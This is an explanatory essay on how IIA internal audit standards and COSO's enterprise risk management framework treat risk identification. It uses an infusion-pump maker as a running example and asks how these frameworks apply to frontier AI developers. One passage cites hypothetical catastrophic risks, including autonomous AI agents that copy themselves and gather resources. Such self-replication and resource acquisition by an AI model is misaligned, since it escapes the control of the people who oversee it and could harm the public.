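# Internal Audit Standards and COSO Guidance on Assessing Risk Identification, and Their Fit with Frontier AI Developers

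## How companies list their risks and who checks the list

Most large companies keep a risk register, a written list of events that could stop them from reaching their objectives. Finding events to put on the list is called risk identification. The internal audit function, a separate group that does not compile the list, examines how well the company identifies risks, including whether its process would catch a risk nobody has written down yet. It reports its findings to the board of directors.

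The single company-wide list of risks is fairly recent. *Enterprise Risk Management* (Walker and Shenkir, 2018), a guide for the Institute of Management Accountants, describes how companies used to divide the work of tracking risks by department. The treasury watched currencies and interest rates, the insurance group watched fires and accidents, and the information technology group handled security. Everyone assumed that senior executives were watching the strategic risks. In the 1990s some companies began to look at all of these together, under the name enterprise risk management (ERM), because a risk that starts in one department often harms another.

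### One risk on its way to the board

Suppose a company makes infusion pumps for hospitals, and one of its buyers hears that the only supplier of a pressure sensor may close its plant. If she tells nobody, no later step in the process will make up for her silence. Companies therefore let people report risks through workshops, interviews, questionnaires and incident reports. The buyer raises the matter at a quarterly workshop, and her manager enters it in the risk register.

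The entry is then rated, commonly by scoring likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. The purchasing team gives the closure a 4 for likelihood and a 5 for impact, since production would stop within weeks. The result, 20 out of 25, is the inherent risk, meaning the risk before the company responds. The head of purchasing becomes the risk's owner, the named person responsible for it. She could accept the risk, drop the product, or insure against part of the loss. She decides to approve a second supplier and hold six months of stock. The plant is still as likely to close, but a closure would do much less damage, so the impact score drops to 2 and the residual risk (what remains after the response) falls to 8.

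| Field | Entry in the register |
|---|---|
| Risk | Sole supplier closes its sensor plant and pump production stops |
| Owner | Head of purchasing |
| Inherent rating | Likelihood 4 × impact 5 = 20 |
| Response | Approve a second supplier; hold six months of stock |
| Residual rating | Likelihood 4 × impact 2 = 8 |
| Next review | End of the quarter |

A central risk team then gathers the entries from every department, questions the ones that look odd, and passes the largest risks to a committee of executives. The board sees perhaps ten of them and compares them with its risk appetite, the amount of risk it is willing to accept.

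By then several people have handled the sensor risk, and any of them could have dropped it or softened it. The scores are judgements that a few people reached in a meeting, though multiplying them makes them look exact. The larger weakness is that a register holds only the risks somebody entered. A company can have two hundred entries, all with owners and review dates, and still lack the one that matters, and nothing in the register will show the gap. Walker and Shenkir acknowledge that even a robust process will miss some risks, so they want every company to have a crisis plan as well.

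### The two bodies behind the practice

Two private organizations shape most of this work. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) is the professional association of the people who do the checking. It dates from 1941 and has more than 265,000 members, according to the IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), a newsletter for boards. It also certifies auditors and, through a separate board, sets the rules of the profession. The current rules, the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), apply to anyone who provides internal audit services, whether employee or outside contractor. The word "must" marks a requirement, while "should" and "may" mark common or preferred practice, so not everything the standards call for is required.

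The other organization, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), addresses the company and its managers. It is a joint venture of five associations: the American Accounting Association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, Financial Executives International, the Institute of Management Accountants and the IIA. COSO published its first ERM framework in 2004. The accounting firm PwC wrote the current edition, *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017), which ties risk more closely to the choice of strategy. COSO also publishes a separate framework on internal control, and neither replaces the other.

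COSO calls the register a risk inventory. It describes enterprise risk management (ERM) as "more than a risk listing", since ERM also includes the culture and daily practices by which managers act on the risks they have listed. Under COSO's framework, management has overall responsibility for managing risk, and the board oversees that work. The framework is not legally binding by itself. Companies adopt it because it is widely understood, and auditors often use it as a benchmark.

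ISO 31000, the other well-known framework, is from the International Organization for Standardization. It sets out a short, general process for managing any kind of risk at any level of an organization. COSO's framework is longer and starts from the company's board, strategy and performance.

### Three lines, and a way past management

If the people who run a risk were also the only people to report on it, the board would hear what they chose to tell it. The usual answer is a division of labour known as the Three Lines Model. In the wording that stood until July 2026, the IIA set out these roles:

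- The first line makes and delivers the company's products. It runs the risks and remains responsible for managing them. In the pump company this is the purchasing department.
- The second line helps with expertise, monitors, and challenges what the first line reports. The central risk team belongs here, along with compliance and information security.
- The third line is internal audit, which examines the other two and answers to the board.

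The IIA cautions that the three lines work at the same time despite their numbering, and one person may hold duties in both the first and the second. The firmest boundary is between the second and the third. A chief risk officer may report directly to the board, and in banks the law sometimes requires this, but the IIA still counts second-line work as part of management and "never fully independent" of it.

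Internal audit's independence depends on how its head, the chief audit executive, reports. According to the IIA, the board should hire and fire this person, approve the audit plan and its budget, and meet with the chief audit executive without management present. The chief audit executive may report to a senior manager on administrative matters. Practice in North America seems to follow the main point of this advice. Morrison (2026), in *Internal Audit Function*, summarizes a survey of 373 audit leaders in which most reported functionally to the board, usually through its audit committee, while administrative reporting varied a good deal. The survey relies on the leaders' own answers, and reporting lines don't show how freely an auditor speaks to the board. The organizations surveyed also all had an audit function, which many organizations do not. The IIA acknowledges in its *Statements of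 Position* that internal audit is not mandatory for every organization.

The Three Lines Model grew out of financial services. *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), an article from the risk software vendor Protecht, traces the phrase "three lines of defence" to a 2003 paper in which the British financial regulator noted that many firms already worked this way. The IIA adopted the idea in 2013 and dropped "defence" from the name in 2020, reasoning that managing risk also helps a company create value. On July 8, 2026, it replaced the text again and issued a companion statement on internal audit's role in ERM. Mims (2026), who writes for an accounting firm, finds the core structure unchanged in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*.

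Auditors and risk managers now disagree about how much of the second line's work internal audit may do. Under the new statement on ERM, auditors may help managers identify risks, for instance by running a workshop, as long as they do not own those risks. The chief audit executive may even supervise other assurance functions, with safeguards. A writer at Protecht calls the safeguards sensible but doubts that they settle the worry about auditors reviewing their own work, and he suspects that the profession is expanding its role. He speaks for risk managers, and his firm sells to them, so his suspicion deserves some discount. Auditors also have an interest in the outcome. The IIA's newsletter cites a survey by the IIA's own research foundation and the firm Baker Tilly in which 80% of audit and risk professionals saw no threat to independence in the duties that the second and third lines share.

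The worry is reasonable for risk identification in particular. An auditor who ran the workshop where the sensor came up has a motive to believe that the workshop found everything. The IIA's earlier text clearly barred an audit function from giving assurance on an activity it was running or had recently run, and required the board to get that assurance from someone else.

*3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), from FMSB, a standards body for wholesale financial markets, urges care with intermediate lines such as "1.5" or "1B", because they can blur who is responsible. It also points out that poor culture will undermine a well-designed framework. Employees who hear about a risk have to believe that reporting it is worthwhile.

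### What an auditor's conclusion is worth

The term "internal audit" causes confusion, especially in writing about AI, because it has two meanings, which Schuett (2023) separates in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Many writers use it for any audit that a company's own staff carry out, such as engineers testing their employer's model for bias. In corporate governance, it refers to a specific function that is independent of senior management, reports to the board, and evaluates risk management, controls and governance. A team of model testers who report to the head of research is doing internal auditing only in the loose sense. From here on, the term has the strict corporate governance sense.

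The most familiar external auditors are the accounting firms that check whether a company's financial statements follow a recognized accounting standard. They are more independent than internal auditors, and outsiders can often read their opinion, whereas an internal audit report normally goes to management and the board. Their audits are also narrower, so an accounting firm can approve the pump company's accounts without assessing whether the company knows its risks. External specialists can examine other things. Schuett counts METR, a research organization that tests AI models for autonomous abilities, as an external auditor of models, though METR does not describe itself that way. Internal auditors have the advantage of access to people and records throughout the year, and they cover the whole company.

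Most of what the board receives from internal audit is assurance, which the IIA defines as a statement meant to raise confidence in an activity after comparing it with established criteria. Without criteria, an auditor can offer only an opinion. An auditor can test whether every department reviews its risks each quarter and whether new risks reach the risk team within thirty days, but not whether "risk identification is good." Internal auditors also give advice, for example on how to design a risk register. When they advise, they agree the scope with whoever asked for it and do not provide assurance.

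Auditors can give reasonable or limited assurance, depending on the nature, timing and extent of their work. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. The auditor does enough testing to state a positive conclusion, that the process works as the criteria require. For limited assurance, the auditor does less, often mainly interviews and document review, and usually states a negative conclusion, that nothing came to light to suggest the process fails. At the pump company, an auditor seeking limited assurance might read the risk register and talk to a few risk owners. For reasonable assurance, she might check how many of the past year's supply failures the register listed before they happened. This second test is much stronger, but it requires past failures to check.

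### Frontier AI developers and catastrophic risk

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Schuett uses the British government's definition of a frontier model, which is a highly capable general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the abilities of the most advanced ones. Because this definition is relative, the group of frontier developers changes as the technology does.

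These companies also face ordinary risks, such as lawsuits, power shortages and the loss of key staff, which an ordinary risk register can handle. Catastrophic risk sets them apart. This is the possibility of mass casualties or comparably extreme damage, and most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Schuett's examples include a model that gives a terrorist instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, one that finds and exploits weaknesses in software, and autonomous agents that copy themselves and gather resources. He notes that some scholars consider such fears overblown.

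A bank's credit losses are a very different kind of entry in a risk register. Suppose a bank has lent $10,000 to each of 100,000 customers, and its records show that about 2% default in a normal year and that it recovers half of what those customers owe. It can expect to lose about $10 million, set that sum aside, and hold capital against worse years. Similarly, if a factory logs thirty injuries a year and the count falls to fifteen after managers fit new guards to the machines, they have reason to think the guards work. Both companies have a loss history, a record of past harm from which to estimate how often it happens and how bad it gets.

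Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so a developer that lists "model helps someone build a biological weapon" and gives it a 2 for likelihood has nothing like loan default records to base the number on. The risks also change as the product does. Schuett describes how scaling up models can produce new abilities that nobody intended or predicted, so even a careful assessment may be out of date a year later. Some of the danger also comes from people who will look for ways around whatever safeguards the company lists.

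Impact scores are a further problem because companies tend to set the top of the scale at whatever would ruin them. On such a scale, a bankrupting lawsuit and a pandemic both score 5, although the pandemic is worse by any measure that counts deaths. The register records the company's own losses. COSO defines ERM by the value that an organization creates, preserves and realizes, so harm to outsiders counts chiefly when it leads to a lawsuit, a lost licence or a ruined reputation for the company. Once the harm is enough to ruin the company, additional victims don't raise the score. The IIA takes a somewhat wider view, writing in its standards that the effects of internal auditing extend beyond the organization and serve the public interest, but the auditor's report still goes to the board.

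## What the internal audit standards require on risk identification

Until January 2025, auditors could find their duty on risk identification in one place. Standard 2120 of the IIA's 2017 edition required them to evaluate how effective the organization's risk management was and to help improve it. An interpretation printed with the rule explained what "effective" meant. Auditors could call risk management effective if they judged that four things were true:

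- The organization's objectives support its mission and align with it.
- The organization identifies and assesses its significant risks.
- It chooses responses that bring those risks into line with its risk appetite.
- It captures relevant risk information and passes it on in time for staff, managers and the board to do their jobs.

The test on identification is short, and the IIA gave no list of what counts as significant and no method for finding a missing risk. Auditors could gather the evidence over several engagements (single audit assignments) and then look at the results together. At the pump company, they might audit purchasing in March, product safety in June and data security in October, with some attention each time to how the department finds its risks, and then make an overall judgement at the end of the year.

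The IIA's *Implementation Guide Standard 2120*, which was recommended but not binding, set out the method. Auditors begin by learning the company's strategy, its risk appetite and the risks managers have already identified. They read recent risk assessments by senior managers, external auditors and regulators, and look for changes that may have created new risks, such as a new product, a new regulation or a reorganization. The audit function typically makes its own risk assessment too, perhaps using COSO's framework or ISO 31000 as a prompt, and may research industry trends. Using this information, auditors "may independently perform gap analyses" to see whether managers are identifying the significant risks.

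The guide does not spell out the steps of a gap analysis. Suppose the pump company's auditors list the 40 risks they consider significant before they open the register, because the comparison works only if they compile their list separately. They find 33 of the 40 in the register. Of the other seven, two turn out to be trivial, and managers had discussed four and dropped them for stated reasons. Nobody had thought of the last one, the company's reliance on a single supplier for the sensor, and that is a failure of risk identification.

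Even in 2017, the IIA said only that auditors "may" draw up their own list of risks. An auditor could conclude that the company identifies its significant risks without making such a list. The IIA did say that auditors "should" alert managers to new risks, and it counted false assurance among the risks that an audit function itself faces.

### "Must" and "should" in the 2024 edition

The IIA issued the current edition of its standards, the *Complete Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), on January 9, 2024, and it took effect a year later. The version on the IIA's website still had those dates in May 2026. The edition contains 52 standards, each with three parts. The requirements use "must", the considerations for implementation use "should" and "may", and the examples of evidence help auditors prepare for an external quality assessment. The IIA does not treat the examples as requirements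 or as the only way to demonstrate conformance.

"Should" is weaker in the 2024 standards than in the 2017 edition. According to the IIA's *Two-way Mapping* (2024), "should" in the 2017 edition meant that the IIA expected conformance unless an auditor's professional judgement justified a departure. The 2024 glossary describes practices marked "should" as "preferred but not required", which on a plain reading means that auditors no longer need a reason to leave them out.

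Much of the "should" material comes from the old implementation guides. The IIA's *Report on the Standard-setting and Public Comment Processes* (2024) explains that the standards board attached the recommended guidance to the requirements so that auditors could find it more easily. The first of the twelve major themes in the public comments on the draft was that the standards seemed too prescriptive. The consulting firm Protiviti notes in *Understanding the Global Internal Audit Standards* that a number of "must" requirements in the draft became "should" considerations in the final text. A practice may therefore appear under "should" more because of what the profession would accept than because of how important the IIA thinks it is.

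### Where the four tests went

No single standard in the 2024 edition replaces Standard 2120. The IIA published a table that matches each sentence of the 2017 edition to its closest counterpart in the 2024 edition, and it matches Standard 2120 mostly to Standard 9.1.

| Standard 2120 (2017) | Closest counterpart in the 2024 edition, according to the IIA |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the effectiveness of risk management and help improve it | 9.1: understand the organization's risk management processes. 14.4: decide whether to recommend changes or agree on actions with managers |
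| Objectives support the mission | None; the IIA deleted this test |
| The organization identifies and assesses significant risks | 9.1: consider how the organization identifies and assesses significant risks |
| Responses fit the risk appetite | 9.1: the same passage |
| Risk information reaches people in time | 9.1: the same passage |

The change of verb matters more than the change of number. Under the old test, auditors had to judge whether the organization identified its significant risks. Under Standard 9.1, the chief audit executive must consider how it does so, in order to develop a good audit strategy and plan. If the chief audit executive of the pump company learns that its risk list depends on quarterly workshops that the purchasing staff rarely attend, she understands the process, but Standard 9.1 does not require her to conclude that it is inadequate.

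The table could give the impression that the IIA has dropped the duty to evaluate, and I would be wrong to leave it there.

 

According to the IIA's *Glossary Comparison* (2024), the definition of internal auditing moved into the glossary with only slight changes, and it still includes evaluating and improving the effectiveness of governance, risk management and control. The definition sets no timetable for this work, but Standard 9.4 requires the audit plan to specify services that support the evaluation and improvement of risk management.

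Domain V of the IIA's standards, which covers carrying out audits, also requires auditors to compare the activity under review with set criteria and follow up any difference as a potential finding. If they find no difference and need no further analysis, Standard 14.2 requires them to give assurance on the effectiveness of the activity's governance, risk management and control.

So the duty to evaluate remains, but its scope depends on what the auditors choose to audit. If the pump company's auditors audit risk identification itself, the 2024 rules impose nearly the same duty as before, with stricter requirements on criteria. If they instead choose payroll, purchasing and a data centre, they will reach conclusions only about those three areas, and could go years without evaluating whether the company as a whole identifies its significant risks.

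Standard 11.3 provides for a conclusion about the whole organization only where a law, an industry rule or the expectations of the board or others call for one. The chief audit executive must then state the request, the criteria, the scope and period, the supporting information and any reliance on other people's work. A board that wants to know whether the company identifies its significant risks can therefore get an answer by asking. The 2017 edition required auditors to make this evaluation whether or not the board asked, although Standard 2120 did not itself require a formal opinion.

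### The yearly risk assessment

Standard 9.1 requires the chief audit executive to understand how the organization identifies and manages risk in four areas: the reliability of its information, the effectiveness and efficiency of its operations, the safeguarding of its assets, and its compliance with laws and regulations. The list comes almost unchanged from a sub-rule of Standard 2120. All four areas concern the organization's own affairs. Harm to other people is not a separate area, though it can fall under operations or compliance, as it would if a pump overdosed patients.

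Standard 9.4 requires a documented assessment of the organization's strategies, objectives and risks at least once a year, the same minimum as in the 2017 edition. The chief audit executive uses this assessment to decide where to send auditors. It is separate from the risk register, which managers use to manage their risks. The resulting audit plan must keep up with changes in the organization's business, risks, systems and culture, and the board must approve the plan and any significant change to it.

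The assessment's weak point is its sources, which must include input from the board and senior managers and the chief audit executive's own understanding of the company's processes. Directors and executives mostly learn about risks through the register and the reports that managers build from it. Suppose the chief audit executive of the pump company interviews the finance director, the head of operations and the chair of the audit committee, and none of them has heard about the sensor supplier. She can document every conversation and rank every department, and her assessment can still leave out the supplier, as the register does.

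The requirements are stronger for risks that somebody has already recognized. If the plan contains no assurance engagement in a high-risk area, the chief audit executive must explain why to the board and senior management. She must also report how limited resources affect coverage, and any restrictions on scope or access to information. For example, if nobody on her team can assess the pump's dosing software, she cannot leave it out without telling them. The requirements of Standard 9.4 mention emerging risks only as an example of why stakeholders might make competing requests for the auditors' time.

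### Relying on other people's work

Internal auditors are rarely the only people who check on risks, so Standard 9.5 requires the chief audit executive to coordinate with other assurance providers, inside and outside the organization, and to consider relying on their work. The IIA tightened the rule on coordination, which was only a "should" in 2017. When auditors rely on someone else's work, they must document the basis for doing so, and they remain responsible for the conclusion.

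The considerations describe how to judge another provider. Auditors look at its conflicts of interest, reporting lines, qualifications and method, and check whether sufficient evidence supports its findings. If the provider falls short on these points, auditors can retest its work or do their own.

One optional way to coordinate is an assurance map, a grid with the organization's significant risk categories down one side and the providers of assurance across the top. Each cell shows how much assurance a provider gives on a risk. The pump company's map might look like this:

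| Risk category | Central risk team | Quality department | Internal audit | Outside reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing errors | Low | High | None | High |
| Misstated accounts | None | None | High | High |
| Theft of patient data | Low | None | Medium | None |
| Supplier failure | Low | None | None | None |

Internal audit and the accounting firm both examine the accounts closely, while hardly anyone looks at suppliers. The chief audit executive might rely more on the accounting firm and move some of her team's hours to purchasing.

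An assurance map shows only risks that someone has already identified. If the buyer had never mentioned the sensor plant, and nobody else had thought about suppliers, the last row would be missing and the map would look better. The map is still useful for finding identified risks that nobody is checking.

Coordination can even make missing risks harder to find. The IIA suggests a shared risk register as one way for assurance providers to coordinate. A shared register saves effort and may be longer than any one team's list because more people contribute to it. But if the auditors work from the same list as everyone else, they have no independent list to compare it with, which a gap analysis requires.

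### Risks found one engagement at a time

Standard 13.2, which covers planning for each engagement, is the requirement most likely to lead auditors to an unrecorded risk. Auditors must gather reliable and sufficient information about the activity under review, including its objectives, its processes and any risk tolerance the organization has set. They must use this information to identify potentially significant risks to the activity's objectives, consider fraud in particular, and rank the risks by significance. They must also find out which criteria managers use to judge whether the activity is succeeding.

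An auditor assigned to purchasing therefore cannot simply copy the department's page of the risk register. Before she tests any controls, she looks for risks in the work itself. She might interview buyers, watch an order go through and review the list of suppliers, and she would very likely notice that the pressure sensor has only one supplier.

This protection covers only the activities that auditors review. If the company has 60 auditable units and the auditors review 12 a year, a new risk could go unreviewed for up to five years. And when auditors have identified the relevant risks in a past engagement, Standard 13.2 requires them only to review and update the earlier assessment, so an old omission can easily carry over.

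The rules for advisory work are looser. The 2017 edition required auditors giving advice to be alert to other significant risks. The IIA matches that duty to a sentence in Standard 13.2 under which a formal, documented risk assessment may not be necessary for advisory services. The explicit duty to watch for other risks is gone, which is a loss because auditors who help run a risk workshop are well placed to hear about new ones. Standard 1.1 still requires auditors to disclose material facts they know if silence could affect the organization's ability to make well-informed decisions. An auditor who learns about the sensor plant while giving advice must therefore disclose it.

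### What an auditor can skip and still conform

Several of the practices that would do most to expose a missing risk are optional.

| Optional practice | Standard | What remains mandatory |
|---|---|---|
| Independently review and validate the key risks that managers have identified | 9.4 | Base the plan on a documented risk assessment, made at least annually |
| Develop a process to identify and assess new and emerging risks | 9.4 | Update the plan in good time when risks change |
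| Gather information on how mature the organization's risk management is | 9.1 | Understand how the organization identifies and assesses significant risks |
| Draw up an assurance map | 9.5 | Coordinate with other providers and document the basis for relying on them |
| Plot risks on a chart of likelihood and impact | 13.2 | Identify the potentially significant risks and rank them |

Independent validation is the most important of these. It is now a "should", where the old gap analysis was a "may", but the task is somewhat different. In a gap analysis, auditors look for significant risks that managers have missed, whereas under Standard 9.4 they review and validate the key risks that managers have identified. The IIA says the purpose is to cover the organization's key risks, so a careful auditor would also look for missing ones. A less careful auditor could confirm that all 200 entries in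 the register are sensible without checking whether any risks are missing.

The same standard recommends that auditors rely on managers' information about risks only after concluding that the company's risk management is effective. If this were a requirement, it would close most of the gap. But a few paragraphs later, the IIA accepts that a chief audit executive with limited resources may need to rely more on managers' risk assessments. Small audit teams are the least able to check whether those assessments are reliable, so the exception applies where the safeguard is most needed.

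The treatment of emerging risks has changed in a similar way. The 2017 edition counted an audit function as effectively managed only when, among other things, it considered trends and emerging issues that could affect the organization. The IIA traces that sentence to considerations about auditors' skills and the audit function's performance objectives. The recommendation in Standard 9.4 is more specific than the 2017 sentence because it calls for a process, but it isn't mandatory. The considerations also suggest that a fast-changing organization may need to update its audit plan every six months, every quarter or even every month. An AI developer fits that description better than a maker of infusion pumps does, but the minimum for both is still one risk assessment a year.

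On a plain reading, the chief audit executive of the pump company could conform by interviewing directors and executives, reading the register, documenting an annual assessment, getting the board to approve the plan, and assessing risks at the start of each assurance engagement. She would not need to compile her own list of risks to compare with the register, because Standards 9.1 and 9.4 do not require her to test it for completeness. A strict assessor might object that someone who takes the register on trust does not really understand how the company identifies risks. This objection has some force, especially within an engagement, because Standard 14.1 requires auditors to evaluate whether their information is reliable.

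The standards require an external quality assessment at least once every five years, which is supposed to catch weak practice. The assessor reports the complete results directly to the board. Examples of evidence for Standard 9.4 include an approved plan, a documented risk assessment, and minutes and notes of discussions. These documents can show that the chief audit executive assessed risks, but not whether the assessment missed any. The IIA also let audit functions with an assessment due in 2025 bring it forward to 2024 under the old rules, so some may not face an outside assessment against the new standards until 2029.

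Auditors may depart from a "must" requirement they cannot meet, but Standard 4.1 requires the chief audit executive to document and communicate the circumstances, the alternative actions, their impact and the reasons. The IIA expects this to be rare and associates it mostly with limited resources or the particular features of a sector or jurisdiction. A one-person audit function is the obvious example.

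### Topical Requirements

The 2024 framework also introduced Topical Requirements, which the IIA describes as mandatory approaches to assessing governance, risk management and control in a given subject area. The Chartered IIA, the professional body for Britain and Ireland, told its members in *New IPPF and global internal audit standards* to expect them on subjects such as cybersecurity.

For the subjects they cover, these rules restore some of what Standard 2120 used to require everywhere, because auditors must assess risk management in the subject, not just understand it. The rules apply when an engagement's scope includes the subject, so an audit function that never examines cybersecurity does not have to follow the cybersecurity rules. If cybersecurity is a high-risk area, however, Standard 9.4 requires the chief audit executive to explain the omission to the board.

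At an AI developer, the cybersecurity rules would apply to an audit of how the company protects its models from theft. An auditor assessing whether one of those models could help someone make a biological weapon would instead have to rely on the general standards and find suitable criteria elsewhere.

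## What COSO's 2017 framework expects of risk identification

Auditors who need criteria for judging risk identification usually turn to COSO's 2017 framework. The executive summary is free, but COSO sells the volumes containing the full framework, according to NC State University's risk management site. COSO still builds on the 2017 edition. *From Guidance to Action* (Luttenton, Samp and Stone, 2026), a practical guide that COSO commissioned, quotes and applies it. An earlier COSO paper on adopting AI, *Realize the Full Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, reproduces its twenty principles.

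COSO describes the framework as a set of principles, not a checklist, so it has no equivalent of the IIA's "must". An auditor can ask to see a documented risk assessment if the IIA requires one, but when COSO states that an organization identifies risk, she has to work out what would count as doing so.

The principles fall under five components. The University of Montana's *COSO ERM Framework Overview* gives each one a sentence, which the table shortens further.

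| Component | Principles |
|---|---|
| Governance and culture | 1 Board oversight of risk; 2 Operating structures; 3 Desired culture; 4 Commitment to core values; 5 Capable people |
| Strategy and objective-setting | 6 Analyze business context; 7 Define risk appetite; 8 Evaluate alternative strategies; 9 Formulate business objectives |
| Performance | 10 Identify risk; 11 Assess severity; 12 Prioritize risks; 13 Respond to risks; 14 Develop a portfolio view |
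| Review and revision | 15 Assess substantial change; 16 Review risk and performance; 17 Improve risk management |
| Information, communication and reporting | 18 Use information systems; 19 Communicate risk information; 20 Report on risk, culture and performance |

Most of what enters the risk inventory depends on Principles 6, 10 and 15, under which managers study the company's situation, use what they learn to list its risks, and look again when something important changes. Principles 7 and 14, on risk appetite and viewing all risks together, matter more once there is a list.

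### Principle 6: business context

Under Principle 6, COSO expects a company to consider how its business context, meaning the external and internal conditions that bear on its strategy, could affect its risks. COSO classifies the external conditions as political, economic, social, technological, legal or environmental. The internal categories are capital, people, process and technology, according to accounting professor James R. Martin's summary of the 2016 draft.

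Risk identification should show managers which assumptions their plans depend on. COSO (2018), a companion volume of fictional cases, gives the example of a university in Southeast Asia. Enrolment has fallen, online MBA programmes abroad are attracting its students, new pension laws have raised its labour costs, and its old computer systems keep disrupting operations. A committee identifies the assumptions in the university's five-year plan, such as growing enrolment and continued government grants, and reports them beside the related objectives and risks. COSO reasons that people who can see an assumption written down can tell sooner when it stops being true.

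The pump company would write down its assumption that the sensor plant stays open. Anyone who reads it can then identify a risk by asking what happens if the plant closes. But people rarely think to write down the things they take most for granted.

Walker (2022), in *Enabling Organizational Agility in an Age of Speed and Disruption*, suggests rating how uncertain a business model's future is, on a scale from easily determined to completely indeterminable. The more uncertain that future is, the less likely it is that making a plan and carrying it out will work. He also warns against the common practice of surveying managers, sorting their answers into strategic, operating and financial risks, and believing that this analyses the company's strategic risks. He would prefer that the company bring in outside data, break its business model down into parts and challenge its main assumptions.

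Frontier AI developers belong near the indeterminable end. Their context includes what the next model will be able to do, which they cannot fully predict. It also includes what a malicious user could do with the model's help, which depends on things the developer does not control, such as how easily someone can order synthetic DNA. The risk team will learn little about either from legal and economic news. An auditor testing Principle 6 at such a company should check whether its model testers and specialists in fields such as biology and computer security contribute to the analysis.

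### Principle 10: identifying risk

Under Principle 10, the organization "identifies risk that impacts the performance of strategy and business objectives". Managers start from the strategy, the objectives and the business context, and look for events that could help or hinder the objectives at every level of the company. COSO's full framework lists six methods for identifying risks. The examples and limits in the table are illustrative.

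| Method | At the pump company | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | The risk team asks buyers what has gone wrong and what could | Subjects the interviewer doesn't raise |
| Workshops | Buyers, engineers and sales staff discuss threats to a new pump | Worries that people won't voice in front of their manager |
| Process analysis | The team maps an order from request to delivery and finds the step with one supplier | Events outside the process on the map |
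| Key indicators | Staff track late sensor deliveries | Risks for which nobody has chosen a measure |
| Data on past events | The team studies earlier supply failures | Events that have never happened |
| Cognitive computing | Software searches large volumes of data for trends | Anything that leaves no trace in the data |

COSO lets each company choose its own mix of methods for identifying risks. A frontier AI developer has no loss history for catastrophic risk, so it relies more on interviews, workshops and process analysis. The results of these methods depend heavily on who takes part. If only lawyers and finance staff attend a workshop, they will probably identify mainly legal and financial risks.

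The questions managers are asked also affect which risks they identify. *Creating and Protecting Value*, a 2020 COSO paper by Anderson and Frigo, suggests starting with a single page added to each unit's budget. On it, managers name the events that could stop them meeting their plan and say how they will monitor and manage them. This adds little work because it uses an existing process. But managers asked what could upset their budget will mostly name things that cost money within the budget year.

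Luttenton and colleagues interviewed a brokerage's chief risk officer who had stopped asking executives "What keeps you up at night?" Instead, he hired people who understood the firm's products and sent them into meetings with their own view of the business. At a transport company, the head of risk management collected the board's assessment separately from management's, and the differences led to better discussions. Both people were describing successes in their own programmes, so their accounts are more useful as ideas for auditors to try than as proof that the methods find more risks.

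COSO also says a risk entry should name something that might happen and the objective it would affect. "Supplier management" names only a subject, and "weak purchasing controls" names a cause. A usable entry would be "the possibility that the only sensor supplier closes its plant and the company misses its delivery target". With that wording, a reader can ask how likely the closure is, what would cause it and which other risks share that cause. Because each entry must name an objective, harm to outsiders fits this format only if it is tied to one.

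Risk identification produces a risk inventory, which can be a plain list at this stage because later principles cover owners, ratings and responses. COSO suggests sorting a long inventory into categories with standard definitions, so that entries from different departments can be combined. Without shared definitions, the central risk team may not notice, for example, that purchasing's "vendor failure" and the data team's "third-party outage" both depend on the same company.

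### Principle 15: substantial change

Under Principle 15, a company identifies and assesses changes that may substantially affect its strategy and business objectives. COSO's internal examples include rapid growth, innovation and changes in leadership or personnel, and its external examples are new regulation and a changing economy. Managers then update the risk inventory and sometimes the strategy. COSO wants this work to be part of running the business, which is more demanding than the IIA's minimum of one risk assessment a year.

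The principle sets no threshold for a substantial change, so a company needs to decide in advance what would prompt it to look again. Luttenton and colleagues call these signals triggers, and attach each one to an assumption, an owner and a response. For a large investment, they suggest reopening the decision if customers are slow to adopt the product, a regulator's timetable slips, costs overrun or the company's dependence on an important vendor changes. The pump company might reopen its sensor entry if deliveries arrive more than ten days late twice in one quarter. An auditor can test such a rule by checking the delivery records and whether anybody reopened the entry when required.

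At a frontier AI developer, obvious triggers would be the end of a large training run, a decision to give a model new tools, or a report that users have bypassed a safeguard. Some developers also set capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards or stop. Thresholds are good triggers for dangers that somebody has already thought of, but they don't cover unexpected abilities, so the company also needs people to review test results for surprises.

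COSO's full framework covers emerging risks under Principle 10, along with new and changing risks. Some appear because the company adopts a new objective, and others because its surroundings change or it learns something new. A risk already in the inventory can also change when an assumption behind it fails. Managers should add an emerging risk to the inventory even if they cannot yet say much about its likelihood. A form that requires a score of 1 to 5 will discourage people from entering a risk they can only describe. A company can avoid this by allowing entries that have a date for the next review but no score.

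Walker also notes that fast-moving companies often do not write down their strategy, so the people looking for risks have no stated objectives to start from. At one large technology company, the risk team listens to all of the chief executive's speeches and interviews to find out what the strategy is. But an auditor would have trouble using a speech as a criterion, since the chief executive may say something different the following month.

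Identifying emerging risks also depends on people being willing to mention early concerns. In a survey that COSO and the accounting and consulting firm Crowe ran for the 2026 guide, only 20% of respondents reported high psychological safety in leadership discussions, meaning that people felt safe to question assumptions and raise concerns. If that is typical, many companies miss emerging risks because people don't speak up, whichever of COSO's six methods they use.

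### Registers that change no decision

Luttenton and colleagues' main complaint in their 2026 guide is that companies produce too many risk documents and use too few of them. In their example, a fictional director, Dana, opens her papers before a meeting and finds a heat map (a coloured grid of likelihood and impact), a list of 25 top risks and a paragraph on risk appetite. She cannot tell from these what has changed or what she should decide. They propose judging every risk document by whether it improves a decision, speeds up its execution or clarifies what happens when conditions change.

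Their survey suggests that many programmes would do badly on this test. Respondents described only 7% of ERM programmes as fully integrated into strategy decisions. They said that 54% were most commonly seen as a compliance or assurance function, and 28% as a strategic partner. While 98% wanted ERM to play a more strategic role, they were risk leaders and practitioners, who would gain influence from it. The 7% figure is more persuasive because it reflects poorly on their own work.

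The test works well for a board report but is risky for an inventory. An entry about a model helping to cause an epidemic may not change any decision for several years. If the risk team deletes entries that have not affected a decision, it is likely to delete the rare and severe ones first. The guide recommends starting with a short list of priority risks, and a small team has good reason to do so, but it would be safer to keep the long list and shorten what goes to the board.

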